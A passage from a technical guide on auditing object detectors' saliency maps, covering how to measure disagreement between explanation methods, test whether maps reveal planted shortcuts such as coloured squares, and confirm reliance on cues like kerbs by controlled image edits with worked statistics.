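The implementations also differed. Zhao and Chan replaced deleted pixels with random values, and the papers selected objects by different criteria. Xiang and colleagues used only 2,000 masks for D-RISE, while the other two papers used 5,000. Using fewer masks would add noise to the D-RISE maps. Because the papers differed in several ways at once, the published figures can't show how much each difference contributed to the disagreement.

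Absolute scores are even less comparable across papers than rankings. ODAM's deletion score for DETR on COCO is 0.150 in one paper and 0.768 in another. No plausible difference in the maps could explain that gap, so the papers must have constructed their curves differently. Seyedmomeni and Keyvanrad tabulate such scores from many papers in their survey, but concede that differences in experimental design prevent a definitive conclusion. A supplier who cites a published deletion score of 0.15 has shown nothing about the maps in the audit. To be comparable, scores have to come from the same detector, the same kind of images and the same test code.

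### Measuring disagreement on one detection

Averages over a dataset also hide how much two maps of the same detection differ. In *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) interviewed data scientists about what counts as disagreement between explanations, turned the answers into measures, and applied them to six explanation methods on four datasets. The methods often disagreed, and practitioners usually resolved the disagreements with improvised rules of thumb. The measures compare which features two explanations rank highest, in what order, and with what sign. All three comparisons can also be applied to image regions.

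The simplest measure of agreement between two maps is the overlap of their top regions. Suppose two maps of the pedestrian each have 40 by 40 cells, or 1,600, and their top 100 cells have 30 in common. The two sets cover 170 cells together, so their IoU is 30 ÷ 170, or 0.18. Two random selections of 100 cells would share about 6 on average (100 × 100 ÷ 1,600). The maps therefore agree far more than chance, yet 70 of the top 100 cells in each map are not in the other's top 100.

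The location of the shared cells also matters. Suppose the 30 shared cells cover the pedestrian, while one map's remaining 70 follow the kerb and the other's are scattered over the sky. The maps then agree that the pedestrian is relevant, which was already obvious, but disagree on the possible shortcut. The engineer should therefore compute the overlap separately for the object and its surroundings.

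Rank correlation compares the whole order. For n regions without ties, it is

ρ = 1 − 6 × (sum of squared rank differences) ÷ (n × (n² − 1))

Suppose one map ranks five regions in the order pedestrian, kerb, shadow, crossing, sky, and another ranks them pedestrian, shadow, crossing, sky, kerb. The kerb's rank differs by three places, and the ranks of the shadow, crossing and sky differ by one each. The squared differences add up to 12, so Spearman's ρ is 1 − 72 ÷ 120, or 0.4.

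Rank correlation over a whole image mostly reflects unimportant cells. If two maps had the same top 100 cells in the same order, but random noise determined the order of the other 1,500, their rank correlation would be below 0.2. Two maps can also have a high rank correlation because they share a smooth background pattern, even though they disagree about the kerb. It is better to average each map over a few outlined regions and then compare the ranks of those regions.

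The signs of the attributions need a separate check, because heatmaps of absolute values would show two methods agreeing even if the kerb raises the score according to one map and lowers it according to the other.

### Deciding what a disagreement means

Two maps can differ because they answer different questions or because at least one is wrong. The following steps help to tell these cases apart:

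1. Make each map twice to measure its noise, as in the randomisation test. If two D-RISE maps of the same detection differ as much as a D-RISE map and an ODAM map do, the disagreement may be only noise.
2. Write down what each map explains: which output, with which sign, at what resolution, and with how much of the image hidden. Then remake the maps to match as closely as possible.
3. If the maps still disagree, outline the region in question and make the four detector runs that hide the region, the object, both or neither. Repeat them with a second fill.
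4. Compare the results with what each map implies. If a map is wrong, look for the cause and check whether it affects other detections.
5. If the two fills give different answers, record the region as unresolved and keep it on the list of suspected shortcuts.

The second step resolves many cases. For example, a map for the class may not highlight the kerb, while a map for the box's lower edge does. Both maps can be right, and an engineer should then report both.

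The third step can also show that both maps are right. If either cue is enough for a detection, the kerb scores 0 on a gradient map and 0.4 with Shapley values. The detector won't miss a pedestrian just because the kerb is absent, which fits the score of 0, but the kerb could cause a false detection on an empty pavement, which fits the 0.4.

Methods can also disagree because one map is wrong. Suppose a gradient map from the last backbone stage of a two-stage detector does not highlight the kerb, a D-RISE map does, and covering the kerb lowers the confidence from 0.85 to 0.60 with both fills. The gradient map is wrong in this case, probably because gradients at that layer stop at the cropped box, and the engineer should stop using that layer to look for context.

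Averaging the maps would hide this error. If three gradient methods use that layer and each gives the kerb 0, while D-RISE gives it 0.6, the average is 0.15. The three methods share one cause of error, so their agreement adds no evidence. The average also depends on how the engineer scales the maps, since a raw D-RISE map has an offset and a gradient map usually doesn't.

Sakib and colleagues tested a more careful combination, which gives extra weight to places where a gradient map and a map made by hiding regions agree. In every run, hiding the top-ranked pixels of the combined map lowered the network's output more than hiding those of the gradient map. But using the map made by hiding regions on its own lowered it even more. Combining the two made the maps more stable under small changes to the image but somewhat less faithful.

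A clear map can still be unfaithful to the model. In the wafer study, Grad-CAM's maps for ResNet18 had nearly the same smooth patch in the upper left corner for every type of defect. They looked tidy but were a poor guide to what the classifier used. On the photographs of industrial products, attention rollout overlapped best with the true defects but had the worst deletion score of the four built-in methods.

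People's preferences are also a weak guide to faithfulness. When Padmanabhan and colleagues asked 52 people to compare maps for Faster R-CNN, the participants preferred integrated gradients with SmoothGrad, which came third of four in the insertion and deletion tests. In a survey of 40 people by Zhao and Chan, ODAM's maps came first in 54 per cent of the rankings and D-RISE's in 35 per cent, but the participants could judge only which map seemed more reasonable. An engineer who expects the detector to use only the pedestrian will probably find a map without the kerb more reasonable, and may discard the one map that shows the shortcut.

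## Testing whether maps reveal a planted shortcut and whether people notice it

Testers can't tell whether a saliency map of an ordinary street scene is correct, because they don't know beforehand which cues the detector relies on. If the map doesn't highlight the kerb, for example, the detector may not use kerbs, or the map may have missed them. Testers can remove this uncertainty by planting a shortcut. They add an artificial cue to the training images, such as a coloured square beside every pedestrian, train a detector on them, and check whether the maps highlight the square.

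Adding a cue doesn't guarantee that the detector learns to use it, so the tester has to measure that as well. One way is to compare accuracy on test images with and without the cue. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, used a more direct measure for image classifiers. (Adebayo had also led the 2018 study that introduced the randomisation tests.) They took images that lacked the cue and that the model did not assign to the cue's class, added the cue, and counted how many switched:

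spurious score = images that switch to the cue's class ÷ all images tested

A model counted as spurious if it scored above 0.85, and as normal if it scored below 0.1 for every cue and class. The equivalent test for a pedestrian detector would be to add the square to images of empty pavement and count how often the detector reports a pedestrian beside it.

### Dots on fire hydrants and stop signs

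Petsiuk and colleagues planted a shortcut to test D-RISE. They put a dot at a top corner of every box around a fire hydrant or stop sign in COCO, and trained YOLOv3 on the altered images for 50 passes. For hydrants, the dot was blue and at the top left. On ordinary test images without dots, average precision was 10.96 per cent lower for hydrants and 12.69 per cent lower for stop signs, but it did not fall for the other classes. These drops are relative, so a score of 60 would fall to about 53. The detector had learned to use the dots but could often detect the objects without them.

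They then moved the dot. When it was far enough from the hydrant, the detector sometimes reported a second hydrant in the background, and the D-RISE map for that false detection highlighted the dot. When the dot was inside the hydrant's box, the detector drew a narrower box, so the dot affected the box's position as well as its label.

In another image, the detector labelled a hydrant as a bottle, and even the researchers who had planted the dot read the same map in two ways. The figure caption attributes the error to the dot, but the main text attributes it to the top of the hydrant, which looks like a bottle top.

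The average map for hydrants had a bright spot at the top left corner. Petsiuk and colleagues suggest that an engineer could have predicted the detector's odd behaviour from this map, but they already knew about the dot when they did the analysis. The conditions were also favourable, because the dot never moved relative to the box and a hydrant gives no natural reason for one corner to be bright. A map that highlighted the kerb below a pedestrian's feet would look much less odd. The paper shows example maps but does not count how many marked the dot.

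### A square outside the box

Yamauchi and colleagues planted a much stronger shortcut in DETR's training data for seven classes: aeroplane, bird, bottle, bus, dog, motorbike and sofa. In about 70 per cent of the data, a square lay just outside the upper right corner of each object's box. The other 30 per cent showed the same kinds of object without squares or labels, so training treated those objects as background. The detector therefore learned to report these objects only when they had a square. Because the square looked the same for every class, the detector still needed the object to choose the label.

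Mean average precision at an IoU threshold of 0.5 was 83.41 on test images with the square and 34.73 on the originals, a relative drop of 58 per cent, compared with 11 to 13 per cent for the dots. The unlabelled objects probably account for much of the difference. A real dataset could have a similar fault if its labellers often skipped pedestrians away from the pavement.

The methods gave very different maps of this detector. Grad-CAM++ and D-RISE marked mainly the square, while SSGrad-CAM++ marked almost the whole box. Yamauchi and colleagues consider VX-CODE the most successful because it showed both cues. It had the best insertion score in six of the seven classes.

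D-RISE and Grad-CAM++ also succeeded at helping someone find an unknown shortcut, because a map that shows a bright square beside an aeroplane and little else is hard to overlook. SSGrad-CAM++ failed at this task because a map that fills the box looks like one from a detector that doesn't rely on a shortcut. VX-CODE is more useful afterwards, when the engineer has to decide how serious the shortcut is, because someone who saw only the D-RISE map might wrongly conclude that the detector ignored the aeroplane.

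D-RISE may have highlighted the square more than the aeroplane because the square was small. Suppose the aeroplane covers four cells of the mask, any one of which is enough to recognise it, and the square lies in a fifth. The similarity is 0.8 if the square and at least one aeroplane cell are visible, and 0 otherwise. If each cell is visible half the time, the visible-minus-hidden difference for the square is 0.8 × 15/16 = 0.75. For each aeroplane cell it is only 0.40 − 0.35 = 0.05, because at least one of the other three is usually visible. The square therefore appears fifteen times as bright as each aeroplane cell, even though the detector needs the aeroplane just as much.

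By the same calculation, a long kerb would look faint on the map if any one stretch of it were enough for the detector. Masking methods show dots and squares best, so success with those cues is weak evidence that the methods would reveal reliance on kerbs, shadows or weather.

### When the reviewer does not know what to look for

In both detector experiments, the people reading the maps knew what they had planted. Adebayo and colleagues tested whether maps would help an engineer who did not know. They trained classifiers to estimate bone age from hand X-rays, grade arthritis from knee X-rays, and recognise dog breeds. They planted a hospital tag, a pattern of stripes or a blurred background that always accompanied one class. The tag, for example, appeared on the hand X-rays of children who had not reached puberty.

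They used SSIM to compare maps in several combinations, of which three matter most here:

- **Known cue:** the biased model's map of an image with the cue, compared with an ideal map that marks only the cue. A high value means that the map shows the shortcut.
- **No warning:** the biased model's map of an image without the cue, compared with the clean model's map of the same image. A high value means that the map gives no sign of a problem.
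- **False alarm:** the clean model's map of an image with the cue, compared with the ideal map. A high value means that the map marks a cue the model doesn't use.

The results for the hospital tag were as follows.

| Method | Known cue, bone age | No warning, bone age | False alarm, bone age | Known cue, dogs | False alarm, dogs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.65 | 0.37 | 0.56 | 0.71 | 0.76 |
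| SmoothGrad | 0.66 | 0.39 | 0.53 | 0.76 | 0.73 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.67 | 0.35 | 0.46 | 0.79 | 0.77 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.81 | 0.75 | 0.61 | 0.88 | 0.81 |

When the image contained the tag, all four methods marked it, both for models that used it and for models that did not. On dog images, the plain gradient's maps resembled the ideal map more closely for the clean model (0.76) than for the biased one (0.71), so a bright tag in a map was not evidence that the model used the shortcut. Guided backpropagation was best at showing the known cue but also gave the most false alarms. None of the methods reliably showed the blurred background, even to someone who knew about it.

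The "no warning" column is harder to interpret. Adebayo and colleagues conclude from it that the maps do not reveal an unknown shortcut. But by their rule of thumb, an SSIM of 0.2 to 0.4 means weak similarity, so three of the methods gave quite different maps for the biased and clean models. Those differences may have been noise. Checking this would require comparing the maps of two clean models trained from different random weights.

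### Would people reject the biased model?

The same paper includes a study of 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model. They rated how likely they were to recommend a dog-breed classifier for use, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). The researchers told one randomly chosen group about possible shortcuts and told the other group nothing.

Some participants saw SmoothGrad maps. Others saw the training images that most influenced a prediction, or concept scores, which measure how strongly a class depends on a feature defined with example images. A control condition showed only the predictions. The table gives the median ratings.

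| Explanation | Clean model, not told | Clean model, told | Biased model, not told | Biased model, told |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad map | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Concept scores | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

The maps had some effect, since the median rating for the biased model was 3 with SmoothGrad and 4 without an explanation. But 3 is the middle of the scale, and Adebayo and colleagues conclude that nobody in the uninformed group clearly rejected the biased model, whatever explanation they saw. Among informed participants, only those shown concept scores clearly rejected it. Concept scores require someone to first choose the cue, such as the hospital tag, as a concept to test.

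The control condition also shows why a study needs clean models. Without any explanation, the clean model's median was 4 among uninformed participants and 3 among informed ones, while the biased model's median was 4 in both groups. The warning seems to have made people more suspicious of the clean model but not of the biased one. *How explainable AI affects human performance* (2024), a systematic review of user studies, lists another study in which maps helped people understand an AI system's problems but could also lead to confirmation bias and misinterpretation.

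### Information in the map that people cannot see

Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022) replied directly to these findings in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, criticizing the SSIM measures among other things. They constructed ideal heatmaps, which marked the planted cue perfectly, and others made of pure noise. On the known-cue measure, the ideal maps scored 1.000 and the noise scored 0.965, whereas Adebayo and colleagues had found an SSIM below 0.001 for two random images. Scaling may explain the difference, because SSIM's two constants make any two maps score as similar if the maps' values are much smaller than the constants. It is therefore safer to use the table above to compare rows than to judge how visible a cue was.

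Cardozo and colleagues replaced the human reviewer with a second neural network that predicted from a single heatmap whether the classifier it came from was biased. For each cue, they trained 100 biased and 100 clean classifiers on computer-generated pictures of simple shapes. They trained the second network on heatmaps from 70 classifiers of each kind and tested it on heatmaps from the other 30 of each, where guessing would be right half the time.

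With integrated gradients, the network was right 72 to 83 per cent of the time on one set of pictures and 99 to 100 per cent on the other. On the second set, it was almost as accurate for pictures from unrelated classes that lacked the cue, even though a person could see nothing unusual in their heatmaps. The maps therefore contained information about the shortcut that people could not use.

An engineer could not use this to find an unknown shortcut. The second network learned from 140 classifiers already labeled as biased or clean, and the biased ones all used the same cue. Building such a training set requires knowing the cue. For a pedestrian detector, it would also require training a couple of hundred detectors for each suspected cue.

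Bacha and George (2025), in *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models*, looked for evidence of a shortcut in the training images instead. They trained a classifier to distinguish sheep from cows and put a red square in the corner of the sheep images. The classifier then often mistook sheep without the square for cows. Grad-CAM's map of one such mistake marked the sheep, because the test image had no square to mark. Similarly, if a detector misses a pedestrian because the road has no kerbs, a map of that image can't mark the missing kerbs.

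Their method scores each training image by how similarly it and the test image would change the model's weights:

influence = cos(gradient of the loss on the test image, gradient of the loss on the training image)

Both gradients are with respect to the weights. The method then computes how this score changes with each pixel of the training image, which gives a heatmap. For the misclassified sheep, the most influential training images were sheep with the red square, and the heatmap marked the square rather than the animal. The heatmap is more informative than the ranking, which alone is weak evidence because the sheep in the training set carried the square anyway. When Bacha and George put the square in a larger share of the training images, accuracy on sheep fell and the method gave the square more weight.

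This is a promising way to investigate missed pedestrians, but the evidence comes from a two-class classifier and a conspicuous square. A street image may contain twenty labelled objects, so an engineer would first have to isolate the loss for the missed pedestrian. Someone would still have to recognise a kerb in the resulting heatmaps as a shortcut.

### What carries over to detectors

The false-alarm figures may not apply to all detector maps. Some of the four methods that Adebayo and colleagues tested tend to mark edges regardless of the model, and a printed tag has sharp edges. D-RISE may give fewer false alarms, but that needs measuring.

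Reviewers of a detector's saliency map can use the bounding box as a reference, and any bright area outside it is worth questioning. An X-ray classifier provides no such boundary. But an object's surroundings can also be legitimate evidence for a detector, so a bright patch of pavement is less suspicious than a bright hospital tag on an X-ray.

The difficulty with diffuse cues should carry over to detectors with little change. If a detector uses haze, camera noise or the colour of the light, the cue has no outline and covers the pedestrian as well as the street. A faithful map would be bright over much of the image, and a reviewer would probably mistake it for noise.

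### What people prefer

Papers on detector maps have mostly given people the easier task of choosing which map they prefer. Petsiuk and colleagues made D-RISE maps for YOLOv3 and YOLOv3-Tiny, a smaller and much less accurate version, using 242 objects that both had detected correctly. They collected five responses per object from 32 online workers. The workers judged YOLOv3's map better in 50.2 per cent of responses and YOLOv3-Tiny's better in 27.4 per cent.

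Zhao and Chan ran a similar test with ODAM on two versions of the detector FCOS, with mean average precisions of 42.3 and 36.6 per cent. Participants chose the more accurate version in 38.2 per cent of responses and the other in 28.6 per cent. Among responses that expressed a preference, the more accurate detector was chosen about 65 per cent of the time in the D-RISE study and 57 per cent in the ODAM study, compared with the 50 per cent expected by chance in both.

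Zhao and Chan surveyed people, asking them to rank four methods by how reasonable their maps seemed. ODAM's average rank was 1.6 and D-RISE's was 2.2.

None of these studies shows that people would find a fault, because the detectors had no planted shortcut and every detection was correct. Participants could have chosen the better detector simply because its maps were tidier, whereas an auditor usually has only one detector and no second map for comparison. High accuracy also doesn't show that a detector avoids shortcuts, since one that relies on kerbs may score higher on test images from the streets it was trained on.

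People's preferences may even make a shortcut harder to find, since those who expect a detector to look at aeroplanes may favour the SSGrad-CAM++ map, which hides the planted square.

Confidence is no better as a measure, because it can rise with little gain in accuracy. Zhao and Chan tested whether people could tell which person in a crowd a map belonged to, and also asked them how sure they were. Participants chose the highest of five confidence levels for 71 per cent of the ODAM maps. They chose it for 84 per cent when the detector had been trained with Odam-Train, which discourages shared surroundings in the maps, but their accuracy rose only from 94.0 to 94.7 per cent.

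### A protocol for a pedestrian detector

To find out whether an audit would catch a shortcut, the team can run the audit on detectors with known faults:

1. Plant different kinds of cue, one per detector. One could be a small painted mark on the pavement, always on the same side of the pedestrian. Another could be a bollard whose position varies. A diffuse cue could be a slight blur or warmer light across images that contain pedestrians. The visible cues should look natural in a street, because a blue square is easier to notice than a kerb.
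2. Keep the labels on every pedestrian, and leave out the cue for about one in ten. This avoids forcing the detector to depend on the cue, as the unlabelled objects did in the experiment with the square.
3. Train clean control detectors on the same photographs with equally many cues, placed without regard to where the pedestrians are. These detectors see the cue just as often but gain nothing from using it. Train several detectors of each kind from different random weights.
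4. Measure reliance on new images. Count how often adding the cue to an empty scene produces a detection, and how often removing it makes the detector miss a pedestrian. Set the limits for "biased" and "clean" beforehand, and keep a separate group for weak reliance, since a cue may matter without reaching a spurious score of 0.85.
5. Make the maps with the same method, settings and number of images as in the real audit. Include images without the cue, and averages if the audit uses them.
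6. Give each reviewer the maps of one detector, without revealing whether it is biased or what the cues are. Ask whether it relies on anything outside the pedestrian, and if so, what and where.
7. Give a second group a list of possible cues, and show a third group the photographs and detections without maps. Don't reuse a reviewer for a cue they have already seen.

The group without maps is essential because reviewers may notice the painted mark just by looking at the photographs. If 60 per cent of that group report the mark and 70 per cent of reviewers with maps do, the maps have added only 10 percentage points.

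A hit is a review of a biased detector that names the planted cue. A general remark that the background looks bright should not count. A false alarm is a review of a clean detector that names the same cue:

hit rate = hits ÷ reviews of biased detectors

false-alarm rate = false alarms ÷ reviews of clean detectors

Reviewers may also report something that nobody planted, such as a real kerb. The team should record these reports separately and test them by experiment before calling them false alarms, because even a control detector may have learned a natural shortcut from the photographs.

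If 20 biased and 20 clean detectors are reviewed once each, and reviewers flag 14 of the biased ones and 6 of the clean ones as biased, the hit rate is 70 per cent and the false-alarm rate is 30 per cent. With so few detectors, the true hit rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 48 to 85 per cent. Having ten people review the same detector would narrow this range less than testing ten detectors, because the reviewers would all see the same maps.

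The value of a warning also depends on how common such shortcuts are. If 10 of every 100 detectors had one, these rates would give 7 correct warnings and 27 false ones, so only about a fifth of the warnings would be right. Of the 66 detectors that passed, 3 would have the shortcut. A supplier should never report hits alone, because a reviewer who flagged every detector would have a perfect hit rate.

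The team should also report the rates separately for each kind of cue, and for images with and without it. If reviewers find the painted mark 90 per cent of the time and the blur 10 per cent, the average of 50 per cent is far from both rates.

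## Confirming a suspected shortcut by changing the image

A bright kerb on a saliency map is a reason to suspect that the detector relies on kerbs. To confirm this, an engineer has to change the kerbs in a set of photographs, leave the pedestrians unchanged and count how many detections disappear. *Not Using the Car to See the Sidewalk* (Shetty, Schiele and Fritz, 2018) measured reliance on context in a similar way, by removing objects from photographs and recording how the outputs of classifiers and segmentation networks changed. The main difficulty is that an edit usually changes more than the intended cue.

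### Designing the test

The test has five steps:

1. Write down the cue and the expected result. "The surroundings matter" is too vague, but "the detector misses more pedestrians when the raised edge beside their feet disappears" could turn out to be false.
2. Choose a change that removes the cue. The engineer can cover it, blur it, repaint it with the texture around it, or replace the whole background.
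3. Hold the pedestrian fixed. Editing tools can alter nearby pixels, so copy the pedestrian's original pixels back into the edited photograph.
4. Make a control change in another copy of the photograph. Use the same tool on an area of the same size and at the same distance from the pedestrian, but without a kerb.
5. Run the detector on the original and both edited copies. For each pedestrian, record whether the detector found them, with what confidence, and where it put the box.

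The test should use different photographs from the ones that raised the suspicion, because a kerb that stood out in a few maps partly by chance will usually have a smaller effect in new ones.

The result can depend on how the image is changed. In *The Elephant in the Room*, Rosenfeld, Zemel and Tsotsos (2018) examined a partly hidden cat that YOLOv3 had labelled as a zebra. Blacking out everything outside the cat's bounding box didn't change the label. Also blacking out everything inside the box except the cat corrected the label to "cat", but when they then put random noise outside the box, it became "dog".

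Filling the area around an object with a plain colour gives it a new background, which can itself affect the result. *Object-Only Is Not Context-Free* (Meivar and Avidan, 2026) studied networks that search a collection for matching objects. When a grey fill around an object made the search fail, the network's description of that object had moved closer to those of objects on plain backgrounds than to those of other objects of its kind. The type of fill matters for detectors too. In tests by Zlotnikov and colleagues, replacing the whole scene behind the objects with a single colour raised the number of misses by an average of 13 per cent, while replacing it with smooth noise raised it by 32 per cent. The kerb test is therefore worth repeating with a second kind of change.

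The choice of edit also determines which cue is tested. If the engineer extends the paving over the kerb, the raised edge disappears but the line between paving and asphalt remains. Extending the asphalt to the nearest wall removes both the edge and the line.

Misses, confidence and box position should stay separate in the results. Günder, Banerjee and colleagues (2023), in *Model-agnostic Body Part Relevance Assessment for Pedestrian Detection*, combine the last two by multiplying the confidence by an overlap score:

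quality = confidence × 2 × shared area ÷ (area of box A + area of box B)

For the pedestrian with a confidence of 0.85, a drop in quality to 0.765 could come from either of two different faults. The box may have moved 4 pixels sideways, or it may have stayed in place while the confidence fell to 0.765.

### What the control change removes

Changing one part of an image can affect detections elsewhere. Rosenfeld and colleagues pasted an object, such as an elephant, into 29 photographs and moved it in small steps. They compared the detector's boxes for the original objects before and after the pasting. Even at positions where the pasted object covered none of those boxes, the average overlap between old and new boxes fell below 0.5 in 4.5 per cent of cases and below 0.99 in 22.4 per cent. Rosenfeld and colleagues suggest several causes, including the pasted object's abrupt edges and chain reactions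 when duplicate boxes are removed. Repainting a kerb could disturb detections in the same ways even if the detector had not used the kerb as a cue.

Mohammad and Younis (2026), in *Shift-Reliance Alignment*, build the control into their definition of reliance. They tested vision-language models, which answer questions about images, by erasing an object and leaving the things that usually accompany it. Reliance on the scene is then

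reliance = error rate when asked about the erased object − error rate when asked about an unrelated absent object

Both questions concern the same edited image, so editing damage that affects both answers equally cancels out. To measure the effect of editing itself, they also repainted object-sized patches of background in 99 images. This changed the two tested models' answers about a tenth as much as erasing the object did.

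### Calculating the effect and its uncertainty

Suppose the engineer tests 500 pedestrians. The detector misses 20 in the original photographs, 45 after the engineer repaints the kerb, and 24 after the control change. Repainting the kerb adds 25 misses, but the control edit, which is the same size, adds 4. The kerb therefore accounts for 45 − 24 = 21 additional misses out of 500 pedestrians, or 4.2 percentage points.

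The uncertainty depends on how many pedestrians the detector misses in both edited copies. The totals would fit these results, for example:

| | Found after control change | Missed after control change |
|---|---|---|
| Found after kerb change | 449 | 6 |
| Missed after kerb change | 27 | 18 |

Let b be the 27 pedestrians missed only after the kerb change, c the 6 missed only after the control change, and n all 500. Then

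effect = (b − c) ÷ n

standard error = √(b + c − (b − c)² ÷ n) ÷ n

The standard error is 1.13 percentage points, which gives a 95 per cent range of 2.0 to 6.4 points. If the kerb made no more difference than the control, the 33 pedestrians with different outcomes should split about evenly, and a split at least as uneven as 27 to 6 would occur only about 3 times in 10,000.

A report should give all four numbers in the table, because the totals of 45 and 24 don't determine the range. If the detector missed different pedestrians in the two copies, with no overlap, the range would be 1.0 to 7.4 points. If it missed the same 24 pedestrians after the kerb change as after the control change, plus 21 others, the range would be 2.4 to 6.0 points.

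The formula assumes that the pedestrians are independent, but several may stand at the same kerb, where one edit affects them all. A bootstrap can account for this. The engineer draws as many photographs as the test set contains, at random and with repeats allowed, and recomputes the effect. After 10,000 repetitions, the middle 95 per cent of the results give the range. Meivar and Avidan also used 10,000 resamples for their paired comparisons, but they resampled individual objects.

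The average can hide large differences between near and distant pedestrians. In Meivar and Avidan's tests, removing the surroundings cut search accuracy to 20 per cent of its original value for the smallest third of objects, and to 80 per cent for the largest third. The networks tested were not detectors, but detectors may also depend more on context when a pedestrian covers few pixels. The engineer should therefore report the effect separately for each range of distances.

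### Lost boxes and lowered confidence

A detector can miss a pedestrian because it produces no suitable box, or because it gives a good box too little confidence. Zlotnikov and colleagues designed their benchmark, *ContextShift*, to separate these failures. In one experiment they took 4,952 photographs, chose one object in each, and placed it on 30 natural backgrounds. They made two measurements:

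- **Candidate rate:** the share of objects with at least one box that has an IoU of 0.5 or more with the true box and a score of at least 0.01.
- **Remaining confidence:** the average highest score among such boxes, counting only objects that have one both before and after the change.

The backgrounds fall into five groups, based on how strongly the object and that type of scene are associated in a large photo collection. The table shows the average change over five detectors.

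| Fit between object and background | Candidate rate | Remaining confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest | −22.5% | −3.3% |
| Low | −7.3% | +0.3% |
| Middle | −3.6% | +0.8% |
| High | −5.9% | +0.7% |
| Highest | −9.9% | −0.6% |

In every group, the candidate rate fell more than the confidence did. Lowering the confidence threshold recovered only some of the missed objects, which fits this result.

The engineer can apply the same check to the 27 pedestrians missed only after the kerb change. If 17 have no candidate and 10 have one with a low score, lowering the threshold could recover at most 10 and would produce more false detections. A candidate may also seem lost because its box has moved. If the pedestrian's box moves 14 pixels sideways, its IoU with the true box falls to 0.48, and it no longer counts. The engineer can detect this by looking at the nearest remaining box.

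Zlotnikov and colleagues also tried to reduce YOLO26's reliance on context by retraining it with about 11,000 additional images in which objects had new backgrounds. The retrained model missed 18 per cent fewer objects in ordinary photographs than a version retrained without those images. But adding images with shrunken objects reduced misses by 21 per cent, so the improvement may have come from more varied training data rather than from weaker reliance on context.

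### Comparing different photographs instead

An engineer can compare photographs that contain a cue with others that don't, instead of editing images. *Measuring the Impact of Scene Level Objects on Object Detection* fine-tuned a YOLOv8 detector of emergency vehicles using 394 images, then compared its results on four test sets of 43 photographs each, all with the same mix of vehicle types.

| Test set | Vehicles detected correctly | Accuracy |
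|---|---|---|
| Random selection | 34 of 54 | 63.0% |
| With people | 25 of 45 | 55.6% |
| With buildings | 40 of 48 | 83.3% |
| With people and buildings | 38 of 58 | 65.5% |

*Measuring the Impact of Scene Level Objects on Object Detection* concludes that buildings contributed strongly to correct detections, but the evidence is weak. If the vehicles are treated as independent, the difference between the building set and the random set has a 95 per cent range of about 4 to 37 percentage points. The photographs also differed in more than their buildings. Vehicles in front of buildings may have been closer to the camera or less hidden. The random set probably also contained buildings, since they were common in the training images.

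Such a comparison is an easy way to find a cue worth testing. To confirm that the detector relies on buildings, the researchers would have to remove the buildings from the same 43 photographs and make a control change of equal size.

### When the map and the test disagree

Galdi and Giot's *Semantically Grounded Explainability for Pedestrian Detection Using Anatomical Proportions and Grid-Based Visualization* shows that the brightest region of a saliency map is not always the one whose removal hurts detection most. They tested a Cascade Mask R-CNN detector on drone footage of university campuses, covering one part of each pedestrian with that part's average colour and running the detector again. They also made maps with Ablation-CAM, which switches off one internal channel at a time and weights that channel's activations by the resulting drop in score.

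The average saliency map of uncovered pedestrians was brightest around the legs, but covering the upper body hurt detection by far the most. In the table, recall is the share of pedestrians the detector found, and precision is the share of its detections that were correct.

| Part covered | Share of box height | Average precision | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 86.51% | 57.38% | 90.28% |
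| Head | 1/8 | 81.98% | 55.09% | 87.45% |
| Legs below the knee | 1/4 | 79.83% | 54.53% | 86.26% |
| Lower half | 1/2 | 68.37% | 49.74% | 80.52% |
| Upper half | 1/2 | 35.25% | 30.22% | 59.96% |

The size of the covered area can't explain the difference between the two halves. Galdi and Giot suggest that the legs provide strong local cues, while the upper body provides the overall structure that stabilises a detection. When they covered the lower half or the legs, the upper body became brighter on the maps, so the detector seems to have used it more.

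Another possible explanation is that Ablation-CAM switches off channels one at a time. Suppose four channels respond to the head, shoulders, arms and chest, and any three of them are enough for a detection. Switching off one changes nothing, so the map leaves the upper body dark. If only one channel responds to the legs, switching it off lowers the score a little, and the legs look bright. Covering the upper body removes all four of its channels at once, and the detection fails. The map and the test can therefore disagree about the upper body and both be correct.

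Part of the drop in performance may also come from misplaced boxes. Based on the recall and precision figures, covering the upper half reduced correct detections per 1,000 pedestrians from 574 to 302 and raised wrong ones from 62 to 202. Some of the new errors may be boxes that surround only the visible legs and so overlap too little with the true box to count as correct.

Günder and colleagues hid many combinations of body parts on 98 large pedestrians in street photographs and found that a RetinaNet detector also relied mainly on the upper body, specifically the torso and face. The torso's importance score was much higher when they covered parts with noise than when they repainted them, so the size of the effect again depended on the edit.

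Brightness is therefore a poor guide to the size of an effect, so an engineer looking for shortcuts should test some dark regions as well as bright ones. If repainting the kerb removes as many detections where it is dark on the map as where it is bright, the map does not help the engineer choose what to test.

### Editing artefacts

An edit can leave traces of the cue it was meant to remove. In Mohammad and Younis's experiment, an object detector still found the erased object in 20 of 100 edited images. They note that traces such as shadows can lead a model to answer that the object is present, which inflates its measured reliance on the scene. Excluding those 20 images lowered the average reliance of 30 models from 0.274 to 0.228, though their ranking hardly changed. A kerb's shadow left along the gutter would have the opposite effect, because the detector could still use it and the kerb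 would seem less important than it is.

Generative tools, which fill a target region with new content, can also alter the image outside it. *Revealing the Gap in Human and VLM Scene Description* (2026) gives an example in which removing a television also removed a pink glow from the wall around it. It measures such changes by comparing the original and edited images outside the target region and a small margin. *Uncovering Faithfulness Gaps in VLMs via Explanation-Driven Counterfactual Testing* (2026) verifies edits with a similar check, which requires enough change inside the target and little outside it. For the kerb test, the unintended change should also be about equal in the kerb and control copies. Otherwise, subtracting the control result does not fully remove the effect of that change.

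Whole backgrounds are harder to generate. *Consistency Beyond Contrast* (2026) reports blurred transitions around the objects and extra objects that disrupted detection. Pasting objects onto real photographs avoids invented content, but the objects may still fit their backgrounds poorly. Zlotnikov and colleagues therefore repeated their test with five levels of blending, from plain cut-and-paste to strong smoothing. The size of the loss varied with the level of blending, but the pattern across backgrounds remained.

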